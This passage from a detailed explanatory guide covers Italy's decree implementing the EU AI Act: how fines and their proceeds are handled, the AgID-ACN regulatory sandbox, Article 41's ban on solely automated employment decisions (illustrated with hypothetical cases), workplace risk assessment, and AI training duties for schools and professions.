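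Regulators can still act on what companies did before the decree took effect. ACN can order a company to correct a system whatever its date of sale, because such an order prevents harm rather than punishing anyone. The Garante can use the GDPR, whose fines have applied since 2018, against earlier conduct that involved personal data. The bans had applied for more than 20 months before the decree took effect, and the transparency duties for less than 12 weeks.

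The ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material and the marking duty for older systems both took effect on 2 December, as Tremolada reports in *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?* (2026). A company that offers an image generator can now be fined up to 7% of turnover for breaching the ban and up to 1.5% for breaching the marking duty if it is a large group.

It is unclear whether any authority had opened a case under the decree by early December 2026. The first cases will probably concern banned practices or transparency rules.

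### Who keeps the money

ACN and AgID ultimately receive the fines they impose. Under Article 25 of the draft, the money first goes into the state budget. The economy ministry then reassigns ACN's fines to the budget item that funds the agency, which must use them first for its AI work. The economy minister issues a decree returning the full amount of AgID's fines to that agency, also with priority for its work under the legislative decree. Fines imposed by the financial authorities go where each sector's existing rules require.

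Another article of the draft changes ACN's founding law so that the agency can keep fines from all its functions. Previously, the law listed only fines under certain cybersecurity and telecommunications rules. According to the Italian Senate, the change was necessary because later laws, including this decree, gave ACN new powers to impose fines.

An agency that keeps its fines has a financial reason to impose them. If the Rimini hotel chain forgets its chatbot notice, ACN receives nothing for issuing an order under Article 22 but up to €60,000 for imposing a fine. The rules on inspection costs add to this incentive, because companies pay for ACN's checks only if their products are found not to comply. ACN might also prefer one case against a large group to many cases against small firms that together cause more harm.

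Several things limit this incentive. The officials who decide a case don't receive the money, it passes through the economy ministry before reaching the agency, and a court can cancel a fine. Fining small firms would often cost more than it brings in. Italy already has a similar arrangement for the Garante, whose funding includes a share of its privacy fines.

### Enforcement without new spending

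Article 51 of the draft prohibits any new cost to public finances. Law 132/2025 had imposed the same condition, so the government could not have given the authorities extra money in this decree without exceeding Parliament's mandate.

The government defends the clause in two documents included in Senato della Repubblica, an explanatory report and a technical report on costs. The explanatory report cites steady growth in ACN's funding and specialised staff since the agency was created in 2021. ACN's authorised workforce could reach 669 in 2026, but that figure covers the whole agency, which mostly protects Italian networks from cyberattacks. The report doesn't estimate how many people will supervise AI.

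The case for AgID is much weaker. According to the technical report, the agency can take on its new tasks by reallocating existing resources. It already has a unit with highly specialised staff and similar technical functions, which approves and supervises providers of electronic identity and digital trust services, such as electronic signatures. But the explanatory report justifies letting AgID keep its fines by citing "persistent staff shortages" and tasks that are growing in number and complexity.

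Both statements could be true if the electronic identity unit had spare capacity while the rest of AgID was short of staff. The technical report gives no figures to show this. Checking whether a company issues electronic signatures securely is also only partly like judging whether a laboratory can test an AI system for bias.

The technical report has other flaws. It cites a provision of ACN's founding law on that agency's functions to show that AgID's new tasks fit its existing ones. It also describes a decree of 53 articles, although the draft sent to Parliament had 51. The government seems to have adapted the text from another version without checking it closely, which makes its assurance about AgID less convincing.

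Fines are unlikely to fund AgID's enforcement work. The agency can fine only notified bodies and those who give false information, and Italy will have few notified bodies for AI at first. Even a large fine would arrive only after AgID had hired and trained investigators. ACN has a broader source of income, but it also needs inspectors before it can impose fines.

The Bank of Italy has its own budget, while contributions from supervised companies fund CONSOB and IVASS, so all three can pay for AI specialists more easily than AgID can. As a result, a bank's credit-scoring system may receive closer supervision than a hiring program that affects just as many people.

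A shortage of staff could put Italy in breach of the AI Act. Article 70 requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member states must report to the Commission on these resources every two years. Italy's next report is due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties take effect.

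## A start-up that wants to test a system under supervision

Article 57 of the AI Act requires a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment where companies can test AI systems before selling them. The authorities that fine companies for breaking the Act must also help companies in the sandbox. Law 132/2025 had already required AgID and ACN to set up such environments and manage them jointly.

A hypothetical start-up in Padua illustrates how the Italian sandbox would work. The firm has eight employees and is developing software that checks brain scans for signs of bleeding, so that radiologists can read the urgent ones first. Under EU law, the software is a medical device that an outside body must assess, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to it from August 2028, as they will to the Bergamo lift.

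According to Studio Cataldi, the published decree covers the sandbox. The procedure described here comes from Articles 26 to 31 of the draft (*Schema di decreto legislativo*), so details may differ in the final text.

### What a participant gains

The main benefit is guidance. AgID and ACN must explain what they expect, help the firm identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and examine whether its countermeasures work. For example, the AI Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative but gives no numbers, so the Padua firm could ask how many scans it needs from older machines or from elderly patients.

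At the end, the firm receives an exit report on its tests and their results and, if it asks, written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must count both documents in the firm's favour and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. But neither document replaces a certificate, and the notified body still decides whether the software meets the requirements.

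Article 57(12) also protects participants from fines under the AI Act if they keep to the agreed plan and conditions and follow the authorities' guidance in good faith. It covers fines under another law, such as the GDPR, only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the project and gave guidance on it. The draft gave the Garante no role in the sandbox, and the Garante asked the government to correct this. Without the Garante's involvement, the Padua firm could follow every instruction from AgID and ACN and still be fined for misusing patients' data.

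The protection from AI Act fines will be worth little to this firm at first, because most of the Act doesn't apply to development and testing before a product goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 57 doesn't specify whether the protection continues after the firm leaves the sandbox, but it probably covers only what the firm does as a participant.

The firm remains liable under the ordinary rules for damage caused during a test, even though the authorities approved the test. For example, if a radiologist relies on the software, it misses a haemorrhage and the patient suffers brain damage as a result, the patient can claim compensation from the firm. The authorities also keep their corrective powers, and can suspend or end the test if the firm cannot adequately reduce a serious risk.

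### Reusing patients' scans

The Padua firm needs thousands of scans, which the hospital in Bologna has in its archive. But the hospital collected them to treat patients, and data protection law restricts their use for other purposes, especially because they contain health data.

Article 59 of the AI Act provides a legal basis for reusing such data inside a sandbox. It covers only systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain fields: public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, and public services. Detecting disease qualifies. The Turin firm's hiring program probably would not. The conditions include:

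- The firm needs the data to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.
- It keeps the data in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can access.
- The processing does not lead to decisions that affect the patients.
- The firm does not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it.
- It deletes the data when its participation or the permitted storage period ends.

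The ban on decisions that affect patients limits what the firm can test under Article 59. The firm can run the software on old scans and compare the results with the doctors' original diagnoses. If radiologists used the software to decide whose scan to read first, the results would affect those patients, so the firm and the hospital would need a different legal basis. They would also have to follow the EU rules on clinical investigations of medical devices, which include an ethics review.

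### From application to exit

The Coordination Committee sets the strategy, the directors general of AgID and ACN write the detailed rules by joint decree, and an operating group with equal representation from the two agencies handles individual projects.

| Step | Who decides under the draft | What it means for the Padua firm |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of access | The two directors general, with the committee coordinating | The firm learns the eligibility criteria and the services on offer |
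| Priorities | Coordination Committee | Medical software moves up the list if health is a priority |
| Application | Operating group | The group checks whether the application is admissible |
| Admission | Operating group, within the committee's order of selection | The group selects the project or rejects it |
| Test plan | Operating group | The group approves the tests and their timetable |
| Monitoring | Operating group | The group checks results, deadlines and changes to the software |
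| Exit | Not specified; the AI Act leaves the report to the competent authority | The firm receives its exit report |

Suppose the Padua firm applies together with the Bologna hospital. Under the principles in Article 58 of the AI Act, it should have an answer within three months. If the operating group admits the project, the firm agrees a plan with the authorities. The firm might spend four months testing the software on 20,000 archived scans, with a target for the share of haemorrhages the software must detect on each type of scanner.

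The group then follows the tests through logs, audits and a record of every change to the software. That record matters because the firm will probably retrain its model during the tests, and earlier results might not hold for the new version. If the software misses too many haemorrhages on images from older scanners, the firm could add more of those images to its training data and repeat the test. The exit report would describe the problem and the correction, which should help the notified body decide what to check again.

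The draft does not make fully clear who chooses the participants. The operating group selects projects, but the committee defines the "order of selection" of providers. If this means ranking subjects, such as health before transport, the group still makes most of the choices. If it means ranking individual companies, the group would mainly check whether they qualify. The equal split between AgID and ACN could also produce a deadlock, and the draft has no tie-breaking rule. The joint decrees could settle both points.

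Under Article 31, AgID and ACN send the European Commission's AI Office annual reports on what they learn from the sandbox as a whole, starting the year after the sandbox opens. The reports also go to the prime minister's office through the committee, so that the government can consider changing the law. If several medical start-ups struggled with the same unclear requirement, for example, the reports would give the government evidence of the problem.

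### Priority for small firms

Article 26 of the draft gives priority to small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, as Article 62 of the AI Act requires. The directors general will set the preference criteria by decree. Small firms must still meet the eligibility criteria. Large companies can also apply, because the draft provides for broad and equal access.

Under the AI Act's principles, small firms take part free of charge, although the authorities may recover exceptional costs. The Padua firm would still have to pay its engineers while they prepared documents and answered questions, which could be a bigger obstacle than a fee for a company of eight people.

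The Chamber of Deputies' committees had asked for a link with the European Digital Innovation Hubs. Article 29 of the draft already allowed, but did not require, AgID and ACN to involve these hubs, along with testing facilities, laboratories and notified bodies. Notified bodies would take part under AgID's supervision and would have to be careful about giving advice, because the AI Act forbids them to provide consultancy that could compromise their independence.

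### Sandboxes for sectors, regions and several countries

Article 30 of the draft also allows for sandboxes other than the national one. The prime minister would set the rules for each type by regulation, on a proposal from AgID and ACN.

| Type of sandbox | Whom the government must consult |
|---|---|
| Systems with both civilian and military uses | Defence ministry |
| Models and systems for the courts | Justice ministry |
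| Regional or local sandboxes | Unified Conference |
| Joint sandboxes with other member states | Unified Conference |

Veneto could, for instance, host a sandbox for hospital software, which might suit the Padua firm better than a national one. But officials running different regional sandboxes could give different answers to the same question about the AI Act, and the sandboxes would compete for the few public officials who understand both medicine and machine learning. The draft does not explain how a firm would choose between a regional sandbox and the national one.

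The national sandbox can also join cross-border pilot projects and promote mutual recognition of test results. This would help the Padua firm if it wanted to sell in Austria. Article 58 of the AI Act already sets out the principle that participation in a sandbox should have the same legal effects throughout the EU.

### The AI sandbox or the FinTech regime?

Italy created a sandbox for financial technology by decree-law in 2019. Companies can test new banking, investment and insurance services for up to 18 months, and the Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS can apply lighter rules during that time, such as lower capital requirements. The new decree leaves this regime in place.

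Article 30 of the draft also allows financial institutions to use the new AI sandbox to test whether their AI complies with the AI Act. The bank in Verona would use it to find out whether its credit scorer meets the requirements on data quality and human oversight. A start-up that wanted to offer automated insurance under lighter authorisation rules would use the FinTech regime instead.

If the insurance start-up also used AI to set the price of life policies, it would need advice on both insurance law and the AI Act. The draft does not forbid it to use both regimes, but does not explain whether one application would be enough. A separate decree of the prime minister must coordinate the two regimes. AgID and ACN must propose the decree, the financial authorities must agree to it, and the economy ministry must be consulted beforehand.

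Until that decree exists, a company that tests its system only under the FinTech regime takes a legal risk. The AI Act protects participants in an AI regulatory sandbox from fines, but the draft does not recognise the FinTech regime as one, so the company might not be protected.

When a financial project enters the AI sandbox, the financial authorities attend the operating group's meetings on matters within their competence. Article 33 of the draft also gives ACN a seat on the FinTech Committee, which coordinates financial technology policy at the economy ministry. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, economy minister Giorgetti said on 1 December that regulatory testing and this committee should help create the conditions for innovation while protecting savings and financial stability.

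### Universities and research centres

AgID and ACN will need outside experts to judge some projects. An inspector may know how to audit software without knowing which haemorrhages are hard to see on a scan. Article 43 of the draft concerns support from universities and research centres, and Article 28 sets out how they can take part in the sandbox.

The operating group can bring one or more universities or research centres into a project to evaluate a technical question or investigate a particular risk. These institutions can also offer to take part. In the Padua case, a university radiology department could compile a set of difficult scans that the firm had never seen and use it to test the software independently.

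The National Research Council (CNR), Italy's largest public research body, can help validate test methods, analyse risks and carry out independent technical checks. Joint protocols will set the terms. The university and research ministry helps define the technical and scientific requirements for projects within its field.

Most of this support is optional, and the decree allows no new public spending. Members of the operating group receive no fees or expenses. A university might take part because a project interests its researchers, but they have less reason to do routine checks on a commercial product. Departments that already work with industry will probably contribute most, which raises the risk of conflicts of interest. The authorities would need to make sure, for example, that the radiologists who tested the Padua software had no stake in the firm.

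### When the sandbox can open

The EU deadline for national sandboxes is now 2 August 2027. Italy wants to start sooner, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that its sandbox was accepting applications. The draft makes the sandbox depend on several further acts, and none appears to have been adopted.

| Article of the draft | Missing act | Does the Padua firm have to wait for it? |
|---|---|---|
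| 26 | Joint decree on access, management and operation | Yes |
| 28 | Joint decree creating the operating group | Yes |
| 28 | One or more joint decrees on the group's procedures, the services on offer and the eligibility criteria | Yes |
| 30 | Prime minister's regulations on military, judicial, regional and joint sandboxes | No |
| 30 | Prime minister's decree on coordination with the FinTech regime | No |

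AgID and ACN could combine the joint decrees into a single text. The draft sets no deadline for any of these acts, but it requires the eligibility criteria to be consistent with the European Commission's rules on sandboxes under Article 58 of the AI Act.

Spain's experience suggests the deadline will be tight. Spain published its sandbox decree in November 2023 and selected its first twelve projects in April 2025, about 17 months later. At the same pace, Italy would admit its first companies in March 2028, seven months after the EU deadline and five months before the high-risk requirements apply to the Padua firm's software.

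## A worker hired, disciplined or dismissed with the help of AI

The decree's labour rules give workers rights they can enforce in court. The rules took effect on 23 October 2026, more than a year before the AI Act's requirements for high-risk hiring and management software apply.

The main rule, Article 41 of the published decree (Article 40 of the draft), prohibits employers from leaving the final decision about someone's job entirely to software. In NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull'uso illegittimo dell'AI*, the employment lawyer Davide Boffi describes the decree as a fundamental starting point for Italian labour law on AI.

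### Which decisions a person must take

The most detailed account of the published article is Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026). Coinlabs is a financial news site that warns that its AI-produced content may contain errors, so an employer should check the details against the official text. Coinlabs' list of the decisions covered matches the one in Zazoom's *L'intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026), which summarises an article in the online newspaper Linkiesta.

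Article 41 prohibits final decisions to hire someone, change the terms of their job or end it from resulting solely from automated processing. The same rule applies to disciplinary sanctions and performance reviews. The draft required a person with real power to review the system's result, depart from it where necessary and give reasons. According to Coinlabs, the published text reserves the final decision for a person with effective and autonomous power.

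Performance reviews were probably added following the Garante's suggestion in its July opinion. An employer can use a poor review to deny someone a bonus or a promotion, or to justify a dismissal months later.

Workers can't waive the rule by consenting to an automated decision. This makes sense because few applicants would risk a job offer by refusing to consent.

An employer can still use AI to help prepare a decision, for example by comparing sales figures, flagging repeated lateness or suggesting a candidate, provided that a person makes the decision.

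### The exception for screening applications

Under Article 41, searching for candidates and selecting applications don't count as final hiring decisions, even when they exclude someone from the next stage. The government added this clarification in August. Cavalli (2026), in *Curriculum scartati dall'Intelligenza artificiale*, traces its wording to a text a law firm wrote on 24 July.

The exception removes most rejected applicants from the rule. Suppose the Verona bank receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. The Turin firm's program rejects 1,900 of them, and a manager interviews the other 100 applicants and hires 20. Article 41 applies only to the manager's choice, so 1,900 of the 1,980 rejections, or about 96%, fall outside it.

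The exception is practical for employers, since a company with thousands of applications may not be able to read them all. But a program that wrongly marks down older applicants or people with career breaks does most of its harm at this stage, before anyone has looked at their applications.

Rejected applicants still have rights under the GDPR, which an Italian decree cannot override. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and the recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The bank could argue that its automated screening falls under the exception for decisions necessary for entering into a contract. Europe's data protection authorities accept this argument in their guidelines for an employer with an exceptionally high number of applications. Applicants could still ask for a person to intervene, give their own view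 and contest the result. Discrimination law also covers access to employment.

The exception may not apply if the program left only 20 people for the 20 jobs and the manager approved them all without meeting them. An applicant could then argue that the software had also made the final decision.

### What is new in Italian law

Italy already had several rules on automated management, which the decree leaves in place.

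| Existing rule | What it requires | What Article 41 of the decree adds |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents | Consent is no exception, and an unlawful decision is void |
| Law 132/2025, Article 11 | AI at work must be safe, reliable and transparent, and respect dignity and privacy | A specific ban, with a consequence for the decision itself |
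| Legislative Decree 152 of 1997, Article 1-bis | Employers must inform workers and unions about wholly automated decision and monitoring systems | A right to an explanation of an individual decision |
| Workers' Statute (Law 300 of 1970), Article 4 | Equipment that allows remote monitoring of workers needs a union agreement or official authorisation, except for the tools they work with | A rule on how the employer decides, whatever the source of the data |

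The most important addition in Article 41 is an express provision for nullity. Under the GDPR, a worker can complain to the Garante or claim damages, and the Garante can fine the employer. A dismissed worker could also argue in court that a dismissal in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR was void because it violated a mandatory rule, but before Article 41 no Italian law expressly provided for this.

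The AI Act allows this stricter approach, because Article 2(11) lets member states adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

Article 41 may also be narrower than the GDPR in one respect. According to Zazoom's summary of Linkiesta's account, the rule applies to employers that use AI systems. If that is correct, a spreadsheet that automatically selected everyone with more than ten absences for dismissal might fall outside Article 41, because it only follows a rule that a person wrote. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

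### What the employer must tell workers

Employers have to give workers certain information before they start using such a system. Under Article 11 of Law 132/2025, as Catizone (2026) explains, the employer must inform workers about AI in the cases and ways that Article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152 of 1997 lays down. That information includes:

- which aspects of the job the system affects;
- the system's purpose and how it works;
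- the categories of data it uses and the main parameters;
- how people check its decisions and correct errors;
- how accurate it is and whether it could discriminate.

In 2023 the government limited Article 1-bis to wholly automated systems. An employer that follows Article 41 always involves a person in the final decision, so it could claim that its system is not wholly automated and that it has nothing to disclose.

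The new decree may have closed this gap. According to NT+ Lavoro, employers must tell staff about any system that affects decisions, not just those that make decisions on their own. Coinlabs mentions only the information duties the decree refers to, so the exact scope is uncertain. Employers would be safer telling workers about any system that ranks, scores or recommends people.

### The right to an explanation

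After a decision, the worker can ask for an explanation they can understand. A person must be involved in giving it, so an automatic message from the software used in the decision would not be enough. According to Coinlabs, the explanation must include any role AI played and the main parameters considered.

A 1966 law already requires dismissal letters to give specific reasons. An employer could comply by writing that it was closing a night shift and dismissing the least productive workers. A dismissed worker can now also find out whether a program measured productivity and whether it counted sick leave as unproductive time.

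Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right, but only for high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems start in December 2027. The Italian right already applies, and it seems to cover systems that aren't high-risk as well.

The decree leaves unclear how much detail an employer must give. An employer who says "The system considered your productivity" names a parameter but explains little. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that under the GDPR a person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how. Giving the person a complex formula was not enough. Italian judges could apply the same standard to Article 41, although the ruling concerns a different law.

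### A dismissal approved in twelve seconds

Marta, a fictional employee, has picked orders in a warehouse in Piacenza since 2021. Her employer decides to cut three jobs. A program ranks all 180 order pickers by speed, errors and attendance, and puts Marta and two colleagues at the bottom. The warehouse manager opens the list and presses "approve" twelve seconds later. The program then sends three dismissal letters with his signature.

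The employer would argue that the decision was not solely automated because the manager made it. The manager could have rejected the list, and no law sets a minimum time for reviewing it.

Marta's lawyer would probably cite the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the December 2023 ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

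The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that knew how the score worked would not have to explain it to the woman under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank often could not explain it.

The SCHUFA reasoning partly fits Marta's case. The manager relied completely on the ranking, so it could count as an automated decision under the GDPR even though he took the final step himself. But SCHUFA involved two organisations, each of which could say the other was responsible. Marta's employer both ran the program and dismissed her, so there is no similar gap in responsibility. Article 41 also refers to *final* decisions, which makes it harder to treat the ranking alone as the unlawful act.

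She has a more direct argument under Article 41. The manager spent twelve seconds on three people, or four seconds each, which is too little time to open even one personnel file. He could not have assessed the result in that time, so his approval added nothing to the program's decision. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, a company cannot avoid the rule with token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

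Time is only one piece of evidence, as these variations on the case show.

| Invented facts | Was the dismissal solely automated? |
|---|---|
| The manager sees only the names and approves them in twelve seconds | Probably yes |
| He approves in twelve seconds, but spent the previous week studying the three workers' files | Probably no, if the employer can prove it |
| He studies the files for two hours, but head office doesn't let him change the list | Probably yes, because he has no real power |
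| He finds that Marta's score is low because of a back injury, and removes her from the list | No |

A manager who always follows the program may do so because he agrees with it, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that his review was a formality. The evidence would be stronger if he had approved hundreds of recommendations unchanged, never opened the underlying data and had to justify his decisions only when he disagreed with the program.

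Much of this evidence is in the employer's computer system. Under general rules, the employer has to prove that it had valid grounds for a dismissal, but a worker who claims that the dismissal is void normally has to prove the facts that make it void. Marta would therefore need the logs that show when the manager opened the list and what he looked at. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Marta could lawfully sue up to eight months after receiving her letter, and the employer might have deleted the logs by then. As soon as the letter arrives, she should ask for an explanation and ask the employer to preserve the logs.

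Even if Marta loses this argument, her employer must still show that it had a real economic reason to cut the jobs, chose fairly among the pickers and could not offer her another position.

### What a void dismissal gives the worker

A void dismissal has no legal effect, so the employment contract never ended. The court orders the employer to reinstate the worker, whatever the size of the company. This rule is in Article 18 of the Workers' Statute for people hired before 7 March 2015, and in Legislative Decree 23 of 2015 for most people hired since.

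The employer also owes pay from the day of the dismissal until the worker returns, less anything the worker earned elsewhere. The minimum is five months' pay, and the employer must pay the missing social security contributions too. A worker who doesn't want to return can instead choose a further 15 months' pay, which ends the contract.

If Marta earned €1,800 a month and the court ordered her reinstatement after 14 months, her lost pay would be €25,200. If she had earned €6,000 in another job, the employer would owe her €19,200 and would have to take her back. If she chose not to return, she would receive another €27,000, for a total of €46,200.

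Workers hired after March 2015 often get only compensation for an ordinary unjustified dismissal. This is 6 to 36 months' pay in a company with more than 15 employees and half as much in a smaller one. Workers in small companies gain the most from Article 41 because they would rarely get their jobs back without it.

Marta must challenge the dismissal in writing within 60 days of receiving the letter. She then has 180 days to go to court or request conciliation. If she misses either deadline, she loses the claim even though the dismissal was void.

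Even if her dismissal is null, she could lose her job later. If the employer still needs to cut jobs, it can probably make a new decision, this time with a manager who examines each case. It would owe her pay for the period between the two decisions.

### Other decisions that break the rule

According to Coinlabs, the published article voids dismissals and other decisions that breach the ban. The benefit to the worker depends on which decision is voided.

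| Void decision | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Five-day disciplinary suspension | The employer repays the five days' wages and can't count the suspension as a previous offence |
| Transfer to another site | The worker returns to the original site |
| Poor performance review | The employer can't rely on the review and may have to reassess a bonus that depended on it |
| Refusal to hire | The applicant gets no automatic right to the job, but may claim damages |

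A person should already play a part in disciplinary procedures. Under Article 7 of the Workers' Statute, the employer must notify the worker of a charge and, except for an oral reprimand, wait at least five days for a defence before imposing a sanction. If a delivery company's software fined a driver as soon as a delivery was late, the fine would probably breach both rules. If the driver explained that an accident had blocked the road and a manager considered this before deciding, the software's report would only be evidence for the manager's decision.

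Nullity helps rejected applicants least because, unlike dismissed workers, they have no contract to restore. A judge normally can't force a private employer to hire someone it had no duty to hire. A rejected applicant could seek compensation for the lost chance of getting the job. That compensation would depend on how likely she was to succeed, so one of two finalists would have a much stronger claim than one of fifty candidates. If the program had rejected her because of her age or sex, discrimination law would give her better remedies, including an order to end the discrimination and remove its effects.

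### Riders and other platform workers

Article 41 concerns the employment relationship, but many food couriers work as self-employed contractors. The government prepared a separate decree for people who work through digital platforms, to implement an EU directive that member states had to apply by 2 December 2026.

The July draft that Radiocor's *Lavoro* quotes is stricter than Article 41 in some respects. It would void any decision to restrict, suspend or end the contract, or to close the worker's account, that does not come "exclusively" from a human being. Workers could also obtain a written explanation within 15 days of asking, while the accounts of Article 41 mention no deadline. NT+ Lavoro's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l'algoritmo* describes the same principle that only a person may limit or close an account.

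These rules respond to a practice that Italian unions had already challenged in court. In December 2020, in a case brought by three unions in the CGIL confederation, a Bologna court found that Deliveroo's ranking of its riders was discriminatory. The system lowered a rider's score for missing a booked session without cancelling in time, whether the rider had overslept, was ill or was on strike. A manager approving every score would not have corrected the problem, which lay in what the ranking measured.

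### AI in risk assessment and safety training

A program can harm workers without making any decision about their contracts. If the Piacenza warehouse's software sets a target of 150 items an hour, the target may cause back injuries or stress even if the employer never disciplines anyone for missing it.

Article 42 of the published decree deals with this risk by extending the duties in Legislative Decree 81 of 2008, Italy's main law on workplace safety. According to Coinlabs, employers must now include in their risk assessment any AI systems that affect:

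- the organisation of work;
- the pace of production;
- the way people carry out their tasks;
- decisions that matter for safety.

The duty does not depend on whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act. A simple shift-planning program might not be on the Act's high-risk list, but it would belong in the assessment if it affected rest periods. An AI office assistant that corrects spelling probably would not.

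The employer can't delegate the risk assessment. It prepares the assessment with the company's safety officer and, where one is required, its doctor, after consulting the workers' safety representative. If the warehouse introduced a new program that changed how people worked, the employer would have to update the assessment within 30 days. The assessment could compare injuries and overtime before and after the change, and limit the pace the program can set.

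Employers must also inform and train workers on the specific risks of the AI they work with and on the measures that protect them. Marta and her colleagues would need to learn how the program sets the pace, when they may ignore an instruction and whom to tell if a target is unsafe. This duty is separate from the wider obligations to train people in AI, and a general course on how AI works would not meet it.

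The new duties are likely to matter most in jobs where software already directs much of the working day. On the day the decree took effect, the transport workers' union FAST Confsal insisted that an algorithm may support decisions but not make them. Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026) introduces the union's position by describing software that assigns shifts, distributes workloads, reads vehicle data and suggests performance ratings, often in a legal grey area. Of these uses, Article 41 clearly covers only ratings that become performance reviews. An automated shift plan might not count as a change to the employment relationship, so the risk assessment could help a bus driver with an exhausting rota more than the ban on automated decisions.

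Failing to assess risks is already a criminal offence under the 2008 law, but it is less certain how inspectors will treat an otherwise complete assessment that leaves out AI. Employers had only fifteen days to prepare, and the reported rules include no further transition period, so many probably had not updated their documents in time.

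## Schools, universities, professions and public offices: duties to train people

Safety training for workers like Marta is one of several training duties related to AI in Italy. The broadest comes from Article 4 of the AI Act, which covers AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use an AI system sensibly and recognise its risks. The decree adds rules for eight groups, from school pupils to lawyers. Some are binding, while others only allow an institution to do something it could probably have done without them.

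Most of the details below come from Articles 35 to 48 of the draft and its explanatory report. The article numbers are different in the published decree. For example, the article on professional fees was Article 46 in the draft and is now Article 49.

### The literacy rule after the Digital Omnibus

The original Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff and anyone else operating AI systems for them had sufficient AI literacy. They had to consider each person's knowledge and experience, the context, and the people the system would affect. According to *Alfabetizzazione in materia di intelligenza artificiale (IA)* (2026), a notice for engineers from the Ordine degli Ingegneri di Palermo, this duty had applied since 2 February 2025 and national authorities would begin supervising compliance on 2 August 2026.

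The Digital Omnibus then changed the article. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed to remove the duty from companies and have the member states and the Commission encourage training instead. The final text appears to be a compromise. Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. The hospital in Bologna that uses the Turin firm's hiring program could probably comply by offering its recruiters a suitable course.

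Neither version of Article 4 prescribes a number of hours, an exam or a certificate. The draft's list of fines doesn't include Article 4, so ACN probably couldn't fine a company just because its staff lacked training. From December 2027, a separate duty will require deployers of high-risk systems to put competent people in charge of oversight or risk a fine.

The change weakens one of the government's arguments. In the explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica, written before the Omnibus became law, the government argued that the training rules for professionals do not go beyond EU requirements, partly because Article 4 made AI literacy compulsory. The rules are not at risk, because Law 132/2025 separately required the government to provide for such courses.

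### Who has to do what

The table shows how binding the draft is for each group. The decree took effect on 23 October 2026, so a six-month period ends on 23 April 2027.

| Group | What the draft does | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Permits schools to teach AI; obliges the ministry to update its guidelines | Education ministry | None given |
| Teachers | Obliges the minister to set rules for their training | Education minister | None given |
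| Adult learners | Obliges adult education centres to open courses, but leaves the design to them | The centres | None given |
| Students in higher education | Obliges institutions to cover AI, but leaves the form to them | Universities and academies | None given |
| Civil servants | Makes a minister responsible for training policy | Minister for public administration | None given |
| Court staff | Specifies the content of training that the law already required | Justice ministry and the judges' training school | None given |
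| Health workers | Obliges the health authorities to add AI to existing training | National and regional health bodies | 23 April 2027 for most steps |
| Regulated professions | Obliges professional bodies to require a minimum number of hours | National councils | 23 April 2027 |

The deadlines apply only to groups that already have compulsory continuing education. The government has no deadline for schools and universities, which reach far more people.

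### Pupils and curricula

Article 35 of the draft lets schools cover AI in civic education, a compulsory subject that already includes digital citizenship. They may also offer modules that use AI in science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics. Lower secondary schools need not do either. In career guidance, however, schools are to adopt specific initiatives that help pupils choose further study in these subjects.

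The education ministry must update its 2023 guidelines on science and technology teaching and its 2022 guidelines on career guidance. The most important update is to the 2010 national curriculum for the *licei*, the academic upper secondary schools. It will add AI as both a topic and a teaching tool, across existing subjects rather than as a separate one. The *licei* have to follow the national curriculum, so AI teaching, which is now permitted, will eventually be compulsory for their pupils.

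The rule on the curriculum doesn't cover technical and vocational schools, although many of their pupils will start work sooner than others. The regions, which run part of vocational training, may add modules on how AI systems work and how to interpret their results. Tuscany, Puglia, Friuli-Venezia Giulia, Calabria and Sardinia had already passed laws on the subject, so what trainees learn about AI may depend on their region.

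### Teachers and the €100 million

Two articles of the draft deal with teachers, and only one comes with money.

Under Article 37, which covers AI training in general, the education minister must issue a decree on how teachers learn about AI, both before they qualify and during their careers. The training is to cover the responsible use of generative AI, data protection, the critical assessment of online information, and the design of lessons and assessments. The decree will also set out how pupils learn to question AI-generated content, with particular attention to disadvantaged pupils and those with special educational needs. Until the minister issues it, schools follow the guidelines of August 2025. Regional school offices may set up committees of schools to advise on ethics and data protection. Committee members receive no fees or expenses.

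Article 36 provides up to €100 million for a narrower purpose. Its title refers to an "educational emergency" over social media and AI. The education ministry must start a training plan that helps teachers deal with pupils' early and intensive use of social media, which the government links to shorter attention spans, dependence and poorer well-being. The article covers AI mainly because pupils increasingly talk to chatbots and form relationships with them. The teachers would then plan activities for pupils, involving their families where possible.

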